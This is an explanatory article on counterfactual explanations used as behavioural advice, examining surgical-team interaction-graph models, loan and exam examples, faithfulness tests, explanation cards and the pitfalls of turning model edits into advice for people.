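# Counterfactual advice on changing behaviour in teams and classrooms, and when it misleads

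## What does a counterfactual explanation say?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's input that would change the model's prediction. Researchers first proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, to the people affected. Some systems now turn them into advice on how people should behave towards one another, such as whom a member of a surgical team should answer more promptly, what the team should stop talking about, or what tone its leader should take. Teachers and students are an obvious next audience for this advice.

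*From Multimodal Observation to Interpretable Suggestions* (De Luca, Longa and colleagues, 2026) describes one such piece of advice. The researchers trained a model on recordings of simulated knee replacements to predict how observers would rate a team's work. In one example, the team drifts into irrelevant conversation, and the model predicts a low rating for situational awareness, the team's grasp of what is going on around it. The system suggests removing some exchanges between speakers, which the researchers translate into advice to cut off-topic talk. A trainee will probably take this to mean "chat less and you will keep better track of the operation", which may be more than the system has established.

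A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction, such as "refuse" for a loan application or a rating of 3 out of 7. A computer has fitted the function to past cases whose results were recorded. The description consists of features, each of which is one recorded quantity. A loan applicant's features might be income, age and bank balance. A surgical team's features include who spoke in each 15-second stretch, how loudly, and who was handling which instrument. The surgical model receives these features as an interaction graph, a network whose nodes are people and whose links (edges) are exchanges between them.

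The idea started with its simplest case, a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine a bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. The applicant learns something useful without having to understand the model, which may contain millions of numbers. In their general definition, an explanation states that the model returned one score because certain variables had particular values, and would have returned another score if those variables had had different values "and all other variables had remained constant". Most of the trouble with using these explanations as advice comes from the condition that nothing else changes.

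Usually a great many altered inputs would produce the desired prediction, so a system has to pick one, and the usual choice is the cheapest. Write x for the actual input, x′ for an altered one, h for the model, t for the desired prediction and c(x, x′) for the cost of getting from x to x′. The search problem is then:

choose x′ to minimise c(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = t.

Wachter and colleagues solve a softened version of the problem. They keep the model fixed and vary the input x′ to minimise λ(f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model's numerical score and d measures distance. They raise the weight λ step by step until the score is close enough to t.

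The smallest change that would alter a prediction depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For one white student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the network predicted below-average grades. Two distance measures gave different but correct answers about what would have made that prediction average. With plain squared distance, the student needed a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When the researchers instead divided the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

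For two black students in the same data, the answer included being white. This is absurd as advice, but valuable as an explanation because it shows that the prediction depends on race.

### From explaining a decision to advising a person

The practice of giving people reasons for a refusal is older than machine learning. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace it to American credit law, which requires lenders to name the principal reasons for an adverse decision, in practice no more than four. A lender may write only "length of employment", without saying how or in which direction it counted. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to be more precise, and to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better one next time.

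People understand or contest a decision that somebody has already made. To get a different result in future, they need more than a description of the model. Wachter and colleagues wrote that a counterfactual explanation describes only what the model "believes", which need not match reality, so one can produce it without knowing what causes what. They also warned that it could be a poor guide to future behaviour when variables are linked, as when a change of career brings a change of income.

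Others took up the forward-looking purpose anyway. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, credit Ustun and colleagues (2019) with the first step, a search over actions that excludes features nobody can change, such as age or race. Recourse is the field's term for advice to a person on how to get a better decision from a model. Karimi and colleagues object that a counterfactual explanation shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Later papers have not consistently kept this distinction. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the explanations as "actionable guidance" and use the two terms interchangeably. A companion study of surgical teams, De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded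 Interaction Graphs*, defines feedback to the team as counterfactual explanations.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes a student who answers five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and fails a calculus exam. With answer A on question 3 and answer B on question 6, the student would have scored seven and passed. This counterfactual is true, but it is almost useless for next week's resit, because the questions will be different and the student needs to hear about derivatives and integrals instead.

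### Four claims in one sentence

The advice to the surgical team runs together several claims that need quite different evidence. A reader may hear any of these:

1. If the record of this operation lacked those exchanges and were otherwise identical, the model would predict a higher rating.
2. The model would still do so if other things in the record differed a little.
3. If the team set out to chat less, the next record would look like the altered one.
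4. If the team set out to chat less, its work would actually get better.

A counterfactual explanation, if correct, supports only the claim about the identical record. That claim concerns a function, so anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the altered input and reading the result, without a team having to do anything. A suggested change that passes this check is faithful, meaning that making it alone to the input alters the prediction as stated. The check does not show what would happen if a team made the change in an operating theatre. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same calculation, run on an image classifier, finds alterations that people can barely see and that change the predicted class, even though the picture still shows the same thing.

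People rarely reproduce an input exactly, however, so they unknowingly rely on the advice staying valid for similar inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, whom the bank advises to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more, save it, and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance of $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. Both assumptions hold for some models but can fail for others, including random forests (a common type that pools many decision trees), and the applicant has no way to tell which kind the bank is using. The explanation would be formally correct in either case. A surgical team is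 in a worse position, because no two operations produce the same record.

Whether behaviour would produce the altered input is a question about the world, and answering it requires the idea of an intervention. To intervene is to set a variable to a value by acting on the world, usually written do(x), rather than to observe it at that value. A trainer intervenes by asking a team to stop chatting, whereas a researcher who selects recordings of quiet teams only observes. Interventions tend to change more than one variable. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender's model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs resets her length of employment, and the lender may refuse her again. If she instead waits for a raise from her current employer, both features improve, and a smaller raise than the explanation specified may be enough.

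Karimi and colleagues give a numerical example of the second possibility. Suppose a bank lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. If the explanation holds savings constant, it gives $100,000 as the salary needed. But if people in this example save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to get the loan. The raise in the explanation is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary. In a team, the side effects could easily hurt rather than help, because people whom a trainer has told to talk less may also ask fewer important questions.

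The remaining claim, and the one most readers care about, is improvement, which means a change in the real outcome and not just in the prediction. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected applicant could take the degree and become a better programmer. She could also raise her prediction without learning anything, by installing a tool that files trivial updates every day.

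The loan example is a poor guide to the surgical case. A loan applicant benefits from a changed prediction because the model's output determines whether she gets the loan. A surgical team gains nothing from a higher predicted rating in itself, so the first three claims matter to the team only as steps towards the fourth.

The size of an improvement is a causal effect, the difference an intervention makes to the real outcome. If teams that stop chatting at a trainer's request score half a point higher than they otherwise would have, the causal effect is half a point. Such figures are usually averages, which can hide differences between individuals. In a toy model of Beretta's, a doctor is right to prescribe a drug that helps nine patients in ten, even though it harms the tenth.

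Recordings alone seldom reveal a causal effect, because of confounders, which are common causes of the behaviour and the outcome that make the two vary together. For example, an inexperienced leader might both let the conversation wander and lose track of the operation. Chatter and poor awareness would then go together in the recordings even if the chatter did no harm. A model fitted to those recordings could predict ratings quite well from the chatter, and its counterfactual explanations could be faithful to the model, even though silencing the team would not improve awareness.

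The model predicts an outcome measure, a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about. One of the two surgical studies uses observers' ratings, and the other uses operating time. De Luca and colleagues concede that operating time only approximates team performance. They chose it partly because longer operations tend to have more complications, and they cite a study of spinal surgery in which a 15 per cent increase in operating time was associated with a 14 per cent higher risk. But a difficult case can cause both the delay and the complication. Skipping a check would also shorten the operation and so improve the measure, but it would be worse for the patient.

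### Who receives the advice, and what they stand to lose

A setting is high-stakes when acting on a mistake can do serious harm, or harm that is hard to undo. Surgery qualifies. The recordings behind both surgical systems come from simulations, which put no patient at risk, but a trainee may endanger patients later by carrying a habit from the simulator into a real theatre. Decisions on loans, jobs and university places qualify too. König and colleagues stress that an applicant who spends time and money on the recommended change may reapply and be refused again. Similarly, a student who prepares for the resit by memorising two answers may fail again.

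The users differ in how far they can protect themselves. A trainer who runs the debriefing can rewatch the video and judge whether the conversation distracted anyone. Surgeons and nurses remember the operation, but they also have to keep working together, and some of this advice singles out a colleague. In another of De Luca and colleagues' examples, the system recommends that the leader give up a "dominant-aggressive" manner for a calm one. Teachers would often be acting on advice about a student, who bears the consequences. A student reading the advice alone may have nothing to check it against.

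## How does a system decide which interactions a team should change?

The narrowly targeted advice described so far comes from a group at the University of Trento in Italy, which published three methods for producing it between July 2025 and August 2026. Each method turns a recording into an interaction graph, trains a model to predict an outcome from that graph, and then searches for a different graph for which the model predicts a better outcome. The methods differ in where they search for this graph, so the same team could get quite different advice from each.

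### From a recording to a graph

*Boosting Team Modeling through Tempo-Relational Representation Learning* (De Luca, Varni and Passerini, 2025) used recordings of laboratory teams playing a game in which they had to agree on which objects matter most for survival in extreme weather. Twelve teams, from the PAVIS collection, had four members each, including an appointed leader. Another 27, from the ELEA collection, had three or four members and no assigned roles. The recordings last about twelve hours in total, and four raters scored leadership and teamwork at six-minute intervals.

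For surgery, the group used a public collection that Özsoy, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) describe in *MM-OR*. It holds 17 full-length recordings of simulated robot-assisted knee replacements, each about 90 minutes long, and 22 short clips. Real surgeons operated on a foam-wrapped plastic knee, always in the same operating room. Because there was no patient whose recovery could be measured, a model trained on these recordings can predict only features of the operation itself, such as how long it took or how it looked to observers.

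The system cuts each recording into 15-second windows. Everyone present in a window becomes a node in a graph, and whenever somebody speaks, the system draws a link from the speaker to everyone else in the room. De Luca and colleagues chose this rule because people in an operating theatre can usually hear one another, and they acknowledge that it is a simplification. The rule ignores whom the speaker was addressing, so if a nurse asks a question and the surgeon makes a remark to the anaesthetist instead of answering, the graph still gains a link from surgeon to nurse.

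Each node also has features: the person's role, position and movement, the instrument in use, and three measurements of the voice. The August 2026 study adds a numerical summary of the person's words. The software that separated and transcribed the speakers was unreliable, partly because of the noise and partly because the staff switched between German and English, so two people corrected its output by hand. The May 2026 study presents the method as suitable for use during an operation, when nobody would have time for such corrections.

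Advice about tone comes from the three voice measurements. Loudness stands for "activation". The harmonics-to-noise ratio, which measures how much of the sound is clear tone, stands for "control". The alpha ratio, which compares the energy in low and high frequencies, stands for "dominance". Dividing each into high and low gives eight classes:

| Activation | Control | Class if dominance is low | Class if dominance is high |
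|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Withdrawn / Disengaged | Restrained Conflict |
| Low | High | Calm-Cooperative | Quiet Authority |
| High | Low | Agitated / Over-aroused | Dominant-Aggressive |
| High | High | Engaged-Cooperative | Calm Leader |

These labels imply much more than was measured. The "Calm Leader" class covers anyone with a loud, clear voice and a high "dominance" score, whether or not they are calm or lead the team. Only the clarity of the voice separates it from "Dominant-Aggressive". The recording conditions may also affect which label a person gets. Özsoy and colleagues fitted microphones to the head surgeon, the assistant surgeon and the robot technician, whereas both of the 2026 studies that produce advice describe a single microphone for the whole room. A person standing close to that microphone would register as louder, and a saw in the background could make a steady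 voice seem strained.

### From a graph to a prediction

A graph neural network is a model that makes predictions from nodes and links. It starts from the features of each node and updates them in rounds, combining a node's own numbers with a summary of its neighbours':

h′ᵥ = g(hᵥ, Σ m(hᵥ, hᵤ)).

Here hᵥ is the current description of node v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and training determines the functions g and m. After one round, the numbers describing a nurse reflect the people who spoke in that window. Further rounds add information from more distant people and moments.

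The survival-game model, TRENN (Tempo-Relational Neural Network), performs these updates within each window, then passes the sequence of results to a second component that tracks changes over time. This design risks fitting chance patterns when there are so few surgical operations to learn from, so for surgery the group built time into the graph. In TE-RENN (Time-Expanded Relational Neural Network), each person has a separate node for every window, linked to the same person's node in the next window. The May study covers three minutes, divided into 12 windows, so a team of five has 5 × 12 = 60 nodes and 5 × 11 = 55 links through time, plus four links for each person who speaks in a window. The August study doubles the span to six minutes.

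The May study used 14 simulated full knee replacements, as opposed to partial ones. De Luca and colleagues sorted them by how far their duration lay from the average, which gave two slow operations, ten medium and two fast. A model could get ten out of 14 right by answering "medium" every time. The researchers therefore report macro-F1 instead of the share of correct answers. The F1 score for a class combines precision (of the cases that the model put in the class, the share that belong there) with recall (of the cases that belong there, the share that the model found):

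F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A model that always predicts "medium" scores 83 per cent on medium operations and zero on the other two classes, for a macro-F1 of 28 per cent.

TE-RENN reached 70.1 per cent, against 67.3 for the best of the older designs and 61.8 for a random forest that used neither links nor time. The researchers rightly tested each model on teams left out of its training data, but when the test operation was slow, the model had at most one other slow operation to learn from. The reported margin of ±1.0 reflects variation across ten training runs with different random starting points. It does not measure how much the score would change with a different set of 14 operations.

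For the August study, De Luca and colleagues used 15 procedures, nine of them full knee replacements, and predicted observers' ratings instead of duration. Three annotators scored the teams every six minutes on a seven-point scale, using OTAS (Observational Teamwork Assessment for Surgery), an established scheme that covers communication, coordination, cooperation, leadership and situational awareness. The researchers trained a separate model for each of these five areas. Macro-F1 averaged 74.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 for the best older design. The predictions are clearly better than guesswork, but they are wrong often enough that some teams will receive advice for a problem the observers did not see.

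### Removing a contribution

To get from a prediction to a suggestion, the survival-game study borrowed a search method called CoDy. Qu, Gomm and Färber (2024), in *Greedy and CoDy*, developed it to explain predictions about networks that change over time, such as whether a user will edit a particular Wikipedia page. They look for the smallest set of past events whose removal flips the prediction. If G is the history, X the removed events and p the yes-or-no prediction, the condition is

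p(G without X) ≠ p(G).

CoDy considers up to 64 past events, which form more than 10¹⁹ combinations. That is too many to test, so it searches a tree in which the root removes no events and each step down removes one more. In each round, the search picks a branch, favouring those that have already changed the prediction a lot and those it has barely explored. It then runs the model on the history without the removed events, adds new branches below, and updates the scores further up to guide the next choice.

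After at most 300 turns, CoDy returns the smallest set that flips the prediction or, if it has found none, the set that moved the prediction furthest in the right direction. It often returns the second kind. In tests on Wikipedia edits and online messages and forums, one of the best versions found a set that flipped the prediction in 18 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the data and on whether the original prediction was correct.

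Teamwork is predicted as a score rather than a yes or no, so De Luca and colleagues adapted the goal. They searched for the interactions whose removal would most raise the average predicted score across all members and all components of teamwork. In their example, one player of the survival game proposes bringing water and another asks why. A third then forcefully argues the opposite, which discourages the others from speaking. According to the search, the best change is to remove the third player's contribution.

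If the player's manner was the problem, this identifies the right moment. But the model's only features were measurements of the voice, so it had no information about what the player said or whether it was correct. A valid objection in the same tone would have led to the same advice. The search can also only delete, so it cannot suggest making the objection less forcefully, which a trainer might well prefer. In an operating theatre, such advice could discourage people from speaking up about a mistake.

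De Luca and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and did not measure the quality of their explanations. They write that this would have required either known correct explanations or experts able to judge the proposed actions. Qu and colleagues had already noted that counterfactuals could also add events, alter features or shift the timing, but they left these changes out because the number of possibilities would grow enormously.

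### Adding speech and changing tone

The May 2026 study by De Luca and colleagues used two of those options. For each person in each time window, the researchers either added or removed all of that person's interactions and adjusted the voice features to match. With five people and 12 windows, this gave 60 altered graphs, few enough to run the model on each. They then counted how many interactions they had to remove before the prediction moved from slow to medium, or from medium to fast.

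To change tone, De Luca and colleagues switch a person from one voice class to another for the whole three-minute stretch, replacing the actual measurements with the average for the new class. Changing the class in only 10 per cent of cases could raise the predicted performance by about 50 per cent. They conclude that small adjustments can substantially change the prediction. The figure may equally mean that the model, which was fitted to 14 operations, is too sensitive to small changes in its input.

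Either way, the altered record describes an interaction that would almost never happen. Nobody speaks in the average voice of a class for three minutes, and when a surgeon falls silent or changes tone, the rest of the team reacts.

### Borrowing from a team that did well

By August, the group had made this objection its starting point. De Luca and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to change one person's behaviour while ignoring the effects on everyone else and on what follows. Their new method compares the team with another that really existed and earned a high rating. It works as follows:

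1. In advance, the system cuts off each training sequence after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 45 seconds and so on. The trained network turns each of these openings into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the system stores the embedding with the team's rating.
2. For a new team, the system computes the embedding of the opening so far. Among stored openings of the same length with the desired rating, it retrieves the most similar one. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.
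3. It ranks the behaviours in the better team's opening by saliency, meaning how strongly the prediction responds to tiny changes in the features involved.
4. It works down the ranking and compares people in the same role, surgeon with surgeon and nurse with nurse. The first behaviour that the present team lacks becomes the suggestion. If the team lacks none of them, the system adds another 15 seconds and starts again.

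The suggestion therefore describes something that a real team did at the same point in its sequence, which is a clear improvement on cutting a speaker out of the record. But a good team differs from a poor one in many ways at once, and this method picks out one difference because it counts heavily in the prediction for the good team. The gain that the researchers report is the difference between the predictions for the two teams' whole records. It does not show whether the suggestion is faithful, meaning that adding this one behaviour to the present team's record would raise that team's own prediction. There are also few better teams to choose from. The researchers keep one of the 15 procedures for testing and another for checking the model during training, which leaves 13, and not all of those have high ratings.

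In four worked examples, somebody had to translate a change in the graph or the voice features into advice:

- A distracted leader does not answer a nurse's question, and the model predicts poor communication. The system adds links, which the researchers translate as "respond more promptly". Under the rule for drawing links, though, any remark by the leader to anyone in the room would have added them.
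- For the team that drifted into off-topic talk, the system removes links, although the links themselves carry no topic.
- A leader fails to respond to a nurse's request, and the model again predicts poor communication. The change includes lower "activation", which would move the leader into the "Calm-Cooperative" class. The researchers recommend a more composed and responsive style, although what the system measures as activation is loudness.
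- A leader answers a nurse rudely, and the model predicts poor cooperation. The system raises "control" from low to high, which turns "Dominant-Aggressive" into "Calm Leader". A leader could achieve this by saying the same rude words in a clearer voice.

All four pieces of advice are sensible, and a trainer watching the video might have given any of them. But much of their good sense comes from a person who can see what happened and decides what the change in the features must mean when translating it into advice. An automatic version would have to do without that help or get it from another model.

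The researchers also asked two annotators to compare the new method with CoDy on a scale from 0 to 4:

| | Retrieval from a better team | CoDy |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Timing | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Helpfulness | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Minimality (smallness of the change) | 2.0 | 2.3 |

CoDy scored slightly higher on minimality because it always changes a single link. The annotators clearly preferred the new method on everything else, though its score for helpfulness, meaning the effect they expected on performance, was only just above the middle of the scale. No team received the advice, so the scores don't measure what happens when people follow it. The surgical training settings supplied only the recordings, although De Luca and colleagues describe their suggestions as "validated in surgical training settings".

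### Calm leaders and slow operations

The two surgical studies conflict on how a leader should sound. In May, De Luca and colleagues reported that slowdowns often coincide with a leader in the "Calm Leader" class. When they watched the recordings, they also found that operations often slowed down when a surgeon led democratically and talked with people not involved in the current step. Autocratic surgeons who kept to the task tended to speed operations up. In August, the system recommended that an aggressive leader become a "Calm Leader" for the sake of cooperation.

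Both studies use the MM-OR recordings and the same table of voice classes, but not the same set of procedures. The important difference is the outcome measure, which was operating time in the May study and observers' ratings in the August study. Both findings could be right. A leader who stops to explain things may get more cooperation and also take longer, or a difficult case may slow the operation and require a steadier leader. But a surgeon who wants a shorter operation and one who wants a better rating for cooperation would get conflicting hints about the same voice.

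The choice of outcome measure therefore determines much of the advice before any search begins. Predictive accuracy is little help in making that choice. When the group later ran the same type of model on both targets, it reported similar scores, with a macro-F1 of 74.2 per cent for observers' ratings and 72.5 per cent for the duration of each phase of the operation. A hospital using such a system would have to decide how much speed to give up for better cooperation, but a system with a single outcome measure has no input for that trade-off.

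### Asking observers what went wrong

That later comparison comes from a dataset paper, *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics*, also from August 2026. De Luca, Longa and Passerini (2026) collected suggestions from people instead of computing them. They divided the MM-OR recordings into 169 six-minute clips and had three annotators review each one using the video and transcript. The annotators rated the teamwork on several established schemes, then identified the moment that had harmed it most. They named the people involved and the aspect of teamwork that suffered, and described how the team could have behaved differently.

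Communication accounted for about 28 per cent of these moments, monitoring and situational awareness for 23 per cent, and cooperation for 20 per cent. Leadership and coordination made up about 12 per cent each. The annotators named 1.3 people per moment on average, so they mostly attributed the fault to one person's behaviour rather than to an exchange between several people.

The annotators also rated each moment and its alternative from 1 to 5. For how critical the moment was, 65.3 per cent of the scores were 1 or 2, and none was a 5. The instructions partly explain this, since even a team that works well has a worst moment in every six minutes. The alternatives were mostly small changes, and 73.3 per cent scored 2 or 3 for plausibility. Only a quarter scored 4 or 5 for expected improvement. The annotators often had little confidence in their own judgement, with 66.7 per cent of the confidence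 scores at 1 or 2. De Luca and colleagues infer that the annotators often saw other ways to interpret the same scene.

These annotations have an advantage over all three search methods because the people who made them could follow what the team was saying and doing. But the annotations are still opinions about what would have helped. De Luca and colleagues call them inherently subjective and distinguish them from "experimentally validated causal effects". They had ended the May study by saying that experts still needed to validate whether its suggestions were useful in practice.

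Still, the group aims to do more than study recordings. The survival-game study had already described a possible system for the operating theatre that would give feedback to an analyst or directly to the team, during or after the operation. De Luca and colleagues used the new annotations to train models to identify the team members whom annotators had connected with a harmful moment. All the models did better than chance, and TE-RENN did best. The researchers say that the task does not establish who caused a problem, but they hope it will lead to early warnings of failing teamwork and to training tools. Such a warning would single out a person in front of colleagues, based on labels in which the annotators themselves had little confidence.

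## Would the suggested change really alter the model's prediction?

To test whether a suggested change is faithful, a researcher can:

1. write down which parts of the input the advice names, and what value each should take;
2. change those parts of the recorded input and nothing else;
3. run the same model on the edited input;
4. compare the new prediction with the old one and with whatever the advice promised.

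Suppose a model rates a team's communication at 3, and the advice is that quicker answers from the leader would have raised the rating to 6. If the model gives a 6 when the record is edited to show quicker answers, the suggestion is faithful. If it gives a 4, the change raises the prediction but the advice overstates the effect. If it still gives a 3, the advice is wrong about the model. Over many cases, researchers usually report the flip rate, which is the share of edits that change the prediction.

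A suggested change may not alter the model's prediction if the advice describes a different edit from the one the computer tried, or if nobody tried an edit. Search methods such as CoDy avoid the second problem because they run the model on every edit they consider.

### A suggestion without a rerun

The method that De Luca and colleagues published in August 2026, which borrows a behaviour from a better-rated team, seems to have the second problem. The printed algorithm stops once it finds a behaviour that the present team lacks, without adding that behaviour to the team's record and running the model again. Some details of the retrieval, ranking and matching functions are in a supplement, but as described in the main text, none of them does this either. De Luca and colleagues nevertheless write that the changes in their worked examples lead to a higher predicted score.

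A behaviour can greatly affect the prediction for one record and have no effect on another. Suppose a model predicts a rating of 3 + 2ab, where a is 1 if the leader asks for confirmation before each step, b is 1 if the nurse answers promptly, and each is otherwise 0. The good team does both and scores 5. Each behaviour ranks high for that team, because without it the score would fall to 3. The present team does neither and scores 3. If the method recommends prompt answers, the gain it reports is the difference between the two teams' scores, 5 − 3 = 2. But prompt answers alone would leave the present team's score at 3 + 2 × 0 × 1 = 3. A graph neural network can easily contain interactions like this, since it computes each person's numbers partly from those of the people around them.

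Some of the August suggestions may well be faithful. The problem is also easy to fix. A trainer can make the edit, rerun the model, and move on to the next behaviour in the ranking if the prediction doesn't rise. Without that step, the trainer has no particular reason to think that copying the better team's behaviour would change even the prediction.

### What counts as one change to a team?

In their May 2026 study, De Luca and colleagues ran the model on each edited graph. But it is hard to change only one thing in a record of people talking. If a researcher deletes the links that show a nurse speaking, the nurse's node still has a loudness and a tone for those 15 seconds, which contradicts the edit. De Luca and colleagues therefore adjusted the voice features to match. Adding speech is harder, because someone has to decide how the invented remark sounded. The August model also uses the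 speaker's words, so a tester would have to invent those too.

The advice might be "the nurse should speak less", even though the computer changed both the links and the voice. The change in voice alone may have moved the prediction. Running the model on each edit separately would show which one mattered.

Deleting a single link, as CoDy did in the August comparison, creates a different problem because it produces a graph that no recording could. The system always links a speaker to everyone else in the room, but in a team of five, deleting one link leaves a remark that reached only three of the speaker's four colleagues. The model was therefore never trained on a graph like this.

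Switching a leader from "Dominant-Aggressive" to "Calm Leader" should change only the clarity of the voice, but substituting the average voice of the new class can also shift loudness and the alpha ratio. A stricter test would change clarity alone. Another option is to substitute many real voices from the new class and report how many change the prediction.

The same thing happens with ordinary tables of data. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a model predicts a low income for a person who has a bachelor's degree and works 25 hours a week. The counterfactual explanation is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. If an adviser shortens this to "work longer hours", the advice no longer describes the change the computer tested.

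An edit can also be too narrow. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, mention health advice to take more steps without walking any further. Such an edit may change the prediction, but the training data contained nobody like that, so there is little reason to trust the model's answer. Their remedy starts by measuring how strongly each pair of features depends on each other, using a quantity called mutual information:

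ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Σ P(xᵢ, xⱼ) log [P(xᵢ, xⱼ) ÷ (P(xᵢ) P(xⱼ))].

Here P is how often values occur, alone or together. The result is zero if the two features are independent, and it grows as one becomes more predictive of the other. RealAC searches for edits that change the prediction while keeping these dependencies close to those in the original data. It also lets users freeze features that they cannot or do not want to change. Applying this to surgical teams would be difficult, because 14 or 15 operations provide very little data for estimating how dozens of features depend on one another.

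If the tester changes only what the advice names, the edited record may be unrealistic. Letting linked features change too makes the record more realistic, but the new prediction then reflects all the changes together. It makes sense to run both versions, because a suggestion that gives the desired prediction only in the unrealistic one is a poor candidate for advice.

### How much may everything else differ?

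Even a faithful suggestion tells a team little about its next operation if it holds only for one exact record. Günther and colleagues set out what else a person would need to know. Write f for the model's score, t for the score needed for a favourable decision, x₀ for the original input and x_C for the counterfactual. They define three properties:

- Monotonicity in a feature means that going further in the recommended direction never undoes the favourable decision. In symbols, f(x_C + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ is one unit of feature j. The full definition can cover a whole set of inputs around x_C.
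- Stability of the counterfactual means that x_C lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and that f(x) ≥ t everywhere in the box.
- Stability around the input means that x₀ lies inside a box of people whom the model refuses now and would accept after the same change. In symbols, f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)).

The loan applicant who planned to reapply at 34 relied on monotonicity and the stability of the counterfactual. If she passes the advice on to a friend in a similar position, the friend relies on stability around the input.

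Günther and colleagues then prove when a counterfactual is informative, which roughly means that it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. In their first theorem, they show that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is not informative, and that monotonicity alone doesn't make it so. In their second, they show that either kind of stability is enough.

Suppose an applicant knows only that the model's prediction is yes at one exact point. The idea behind the proofs is that a continuous function can pass through that point and still take any values for a finite number of other applicants. Monotonicity extends the known prediction along a line from the point, but the chance that another applicant falls exactly on that line is zero. A box has volume, so other applicants can fall inside it, and their predictions are then known.

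"Informative" is a low bar, though, because a very small box also passes. Günther and colleagues therefore propose explanation cards, which state the limits in ordinary language. They made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks, and it adds the following:

- The advice holds as long as the savings are above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account.
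- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A new job or a change in the number of dependants may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

Few people would guess that opening a checking account could lead to their loan being refused. Without the card, the applicant would have learned this only by being refused again. The card for the income example is similarly surprising, because it shows that the advice to get a master's degree holds only as long as the person doesn't go on to a higher degree.

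These cards are easy to write for a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their savings exceed 100 marks. The answers give the sides of the box. Other models have no such list of questions. Günther and colleagues trained a tree and a random forest on the same Californian income data and show a counterfactual that is stable in the tree but unstable in the forest. For a graph neural network, a provider would have to find the limits another way, such as by testing many nearby records. Neither surgical paper gives such limits for its suggestions.

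The card guarantees that the model will approve the loan if the applicant stays within the limits and the bank keeps the same model. It gives no assurance that having 100 marks in savings would make her any more likely to repay the loan. Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on users, and they leave to future work whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

### Several correct answers

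Two methods can both pass the faithfulness test and still give different advice. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that ten counterfactual algorithms give widely varying explanations for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset whom the model refused. Even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals that differ significantly, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). One response is to run several good methods and offer people a range of options.

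A range of answers is useful when everyone involved wants the same thing, but when they don't, whoever runs the system can pick the answer that suits them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that there is no principled way to choose among counterfactuals. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a bank that tells a woman she needed a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan. The bank does not mention that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but the one left out would embarrass the bank. A hospital could similarly show a suggested change for a nurse and leave out the one for the surgeon.

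The advice may also depend on chance. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models. Even if they are equally accurate overall, they can produce different suggestions for the same team. In both surgical studies, De Luca and colleagues report how much accuracy varied across ten training runs, but not whether the ten resulting models would have produced the same suggestion for a team. This would be easy to check. Before telling a leader to lower their voice, a trainer would want to know if three of the ten models had produced the opposite advice.

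Some explanations vary even without retraining the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of an approximate method that ranks features by importance. Running it twice on the same model and data, with different random seeds, produces two different sets of "important" features.

### Can a language model say what would change its own answer?

In the surgical studies, a program found the edit and a person put it into words. A single language model could read a transcript, rate the team and write advice on what would have earned a higher rating. The advice would probably read well whether or not following it would actually raise the model's rating.

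The test is the same as before, with two precautions. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that a model's verdict on its edited text depends heavily on whether the original prediction and the request for a change are still in the conversation. The tester should therefore submit the edited text in a new conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a single run proves little, because a language model's answers can vary between runs and with details as small as spacing and punctuation. Several runs with slightly different wording are more informative.

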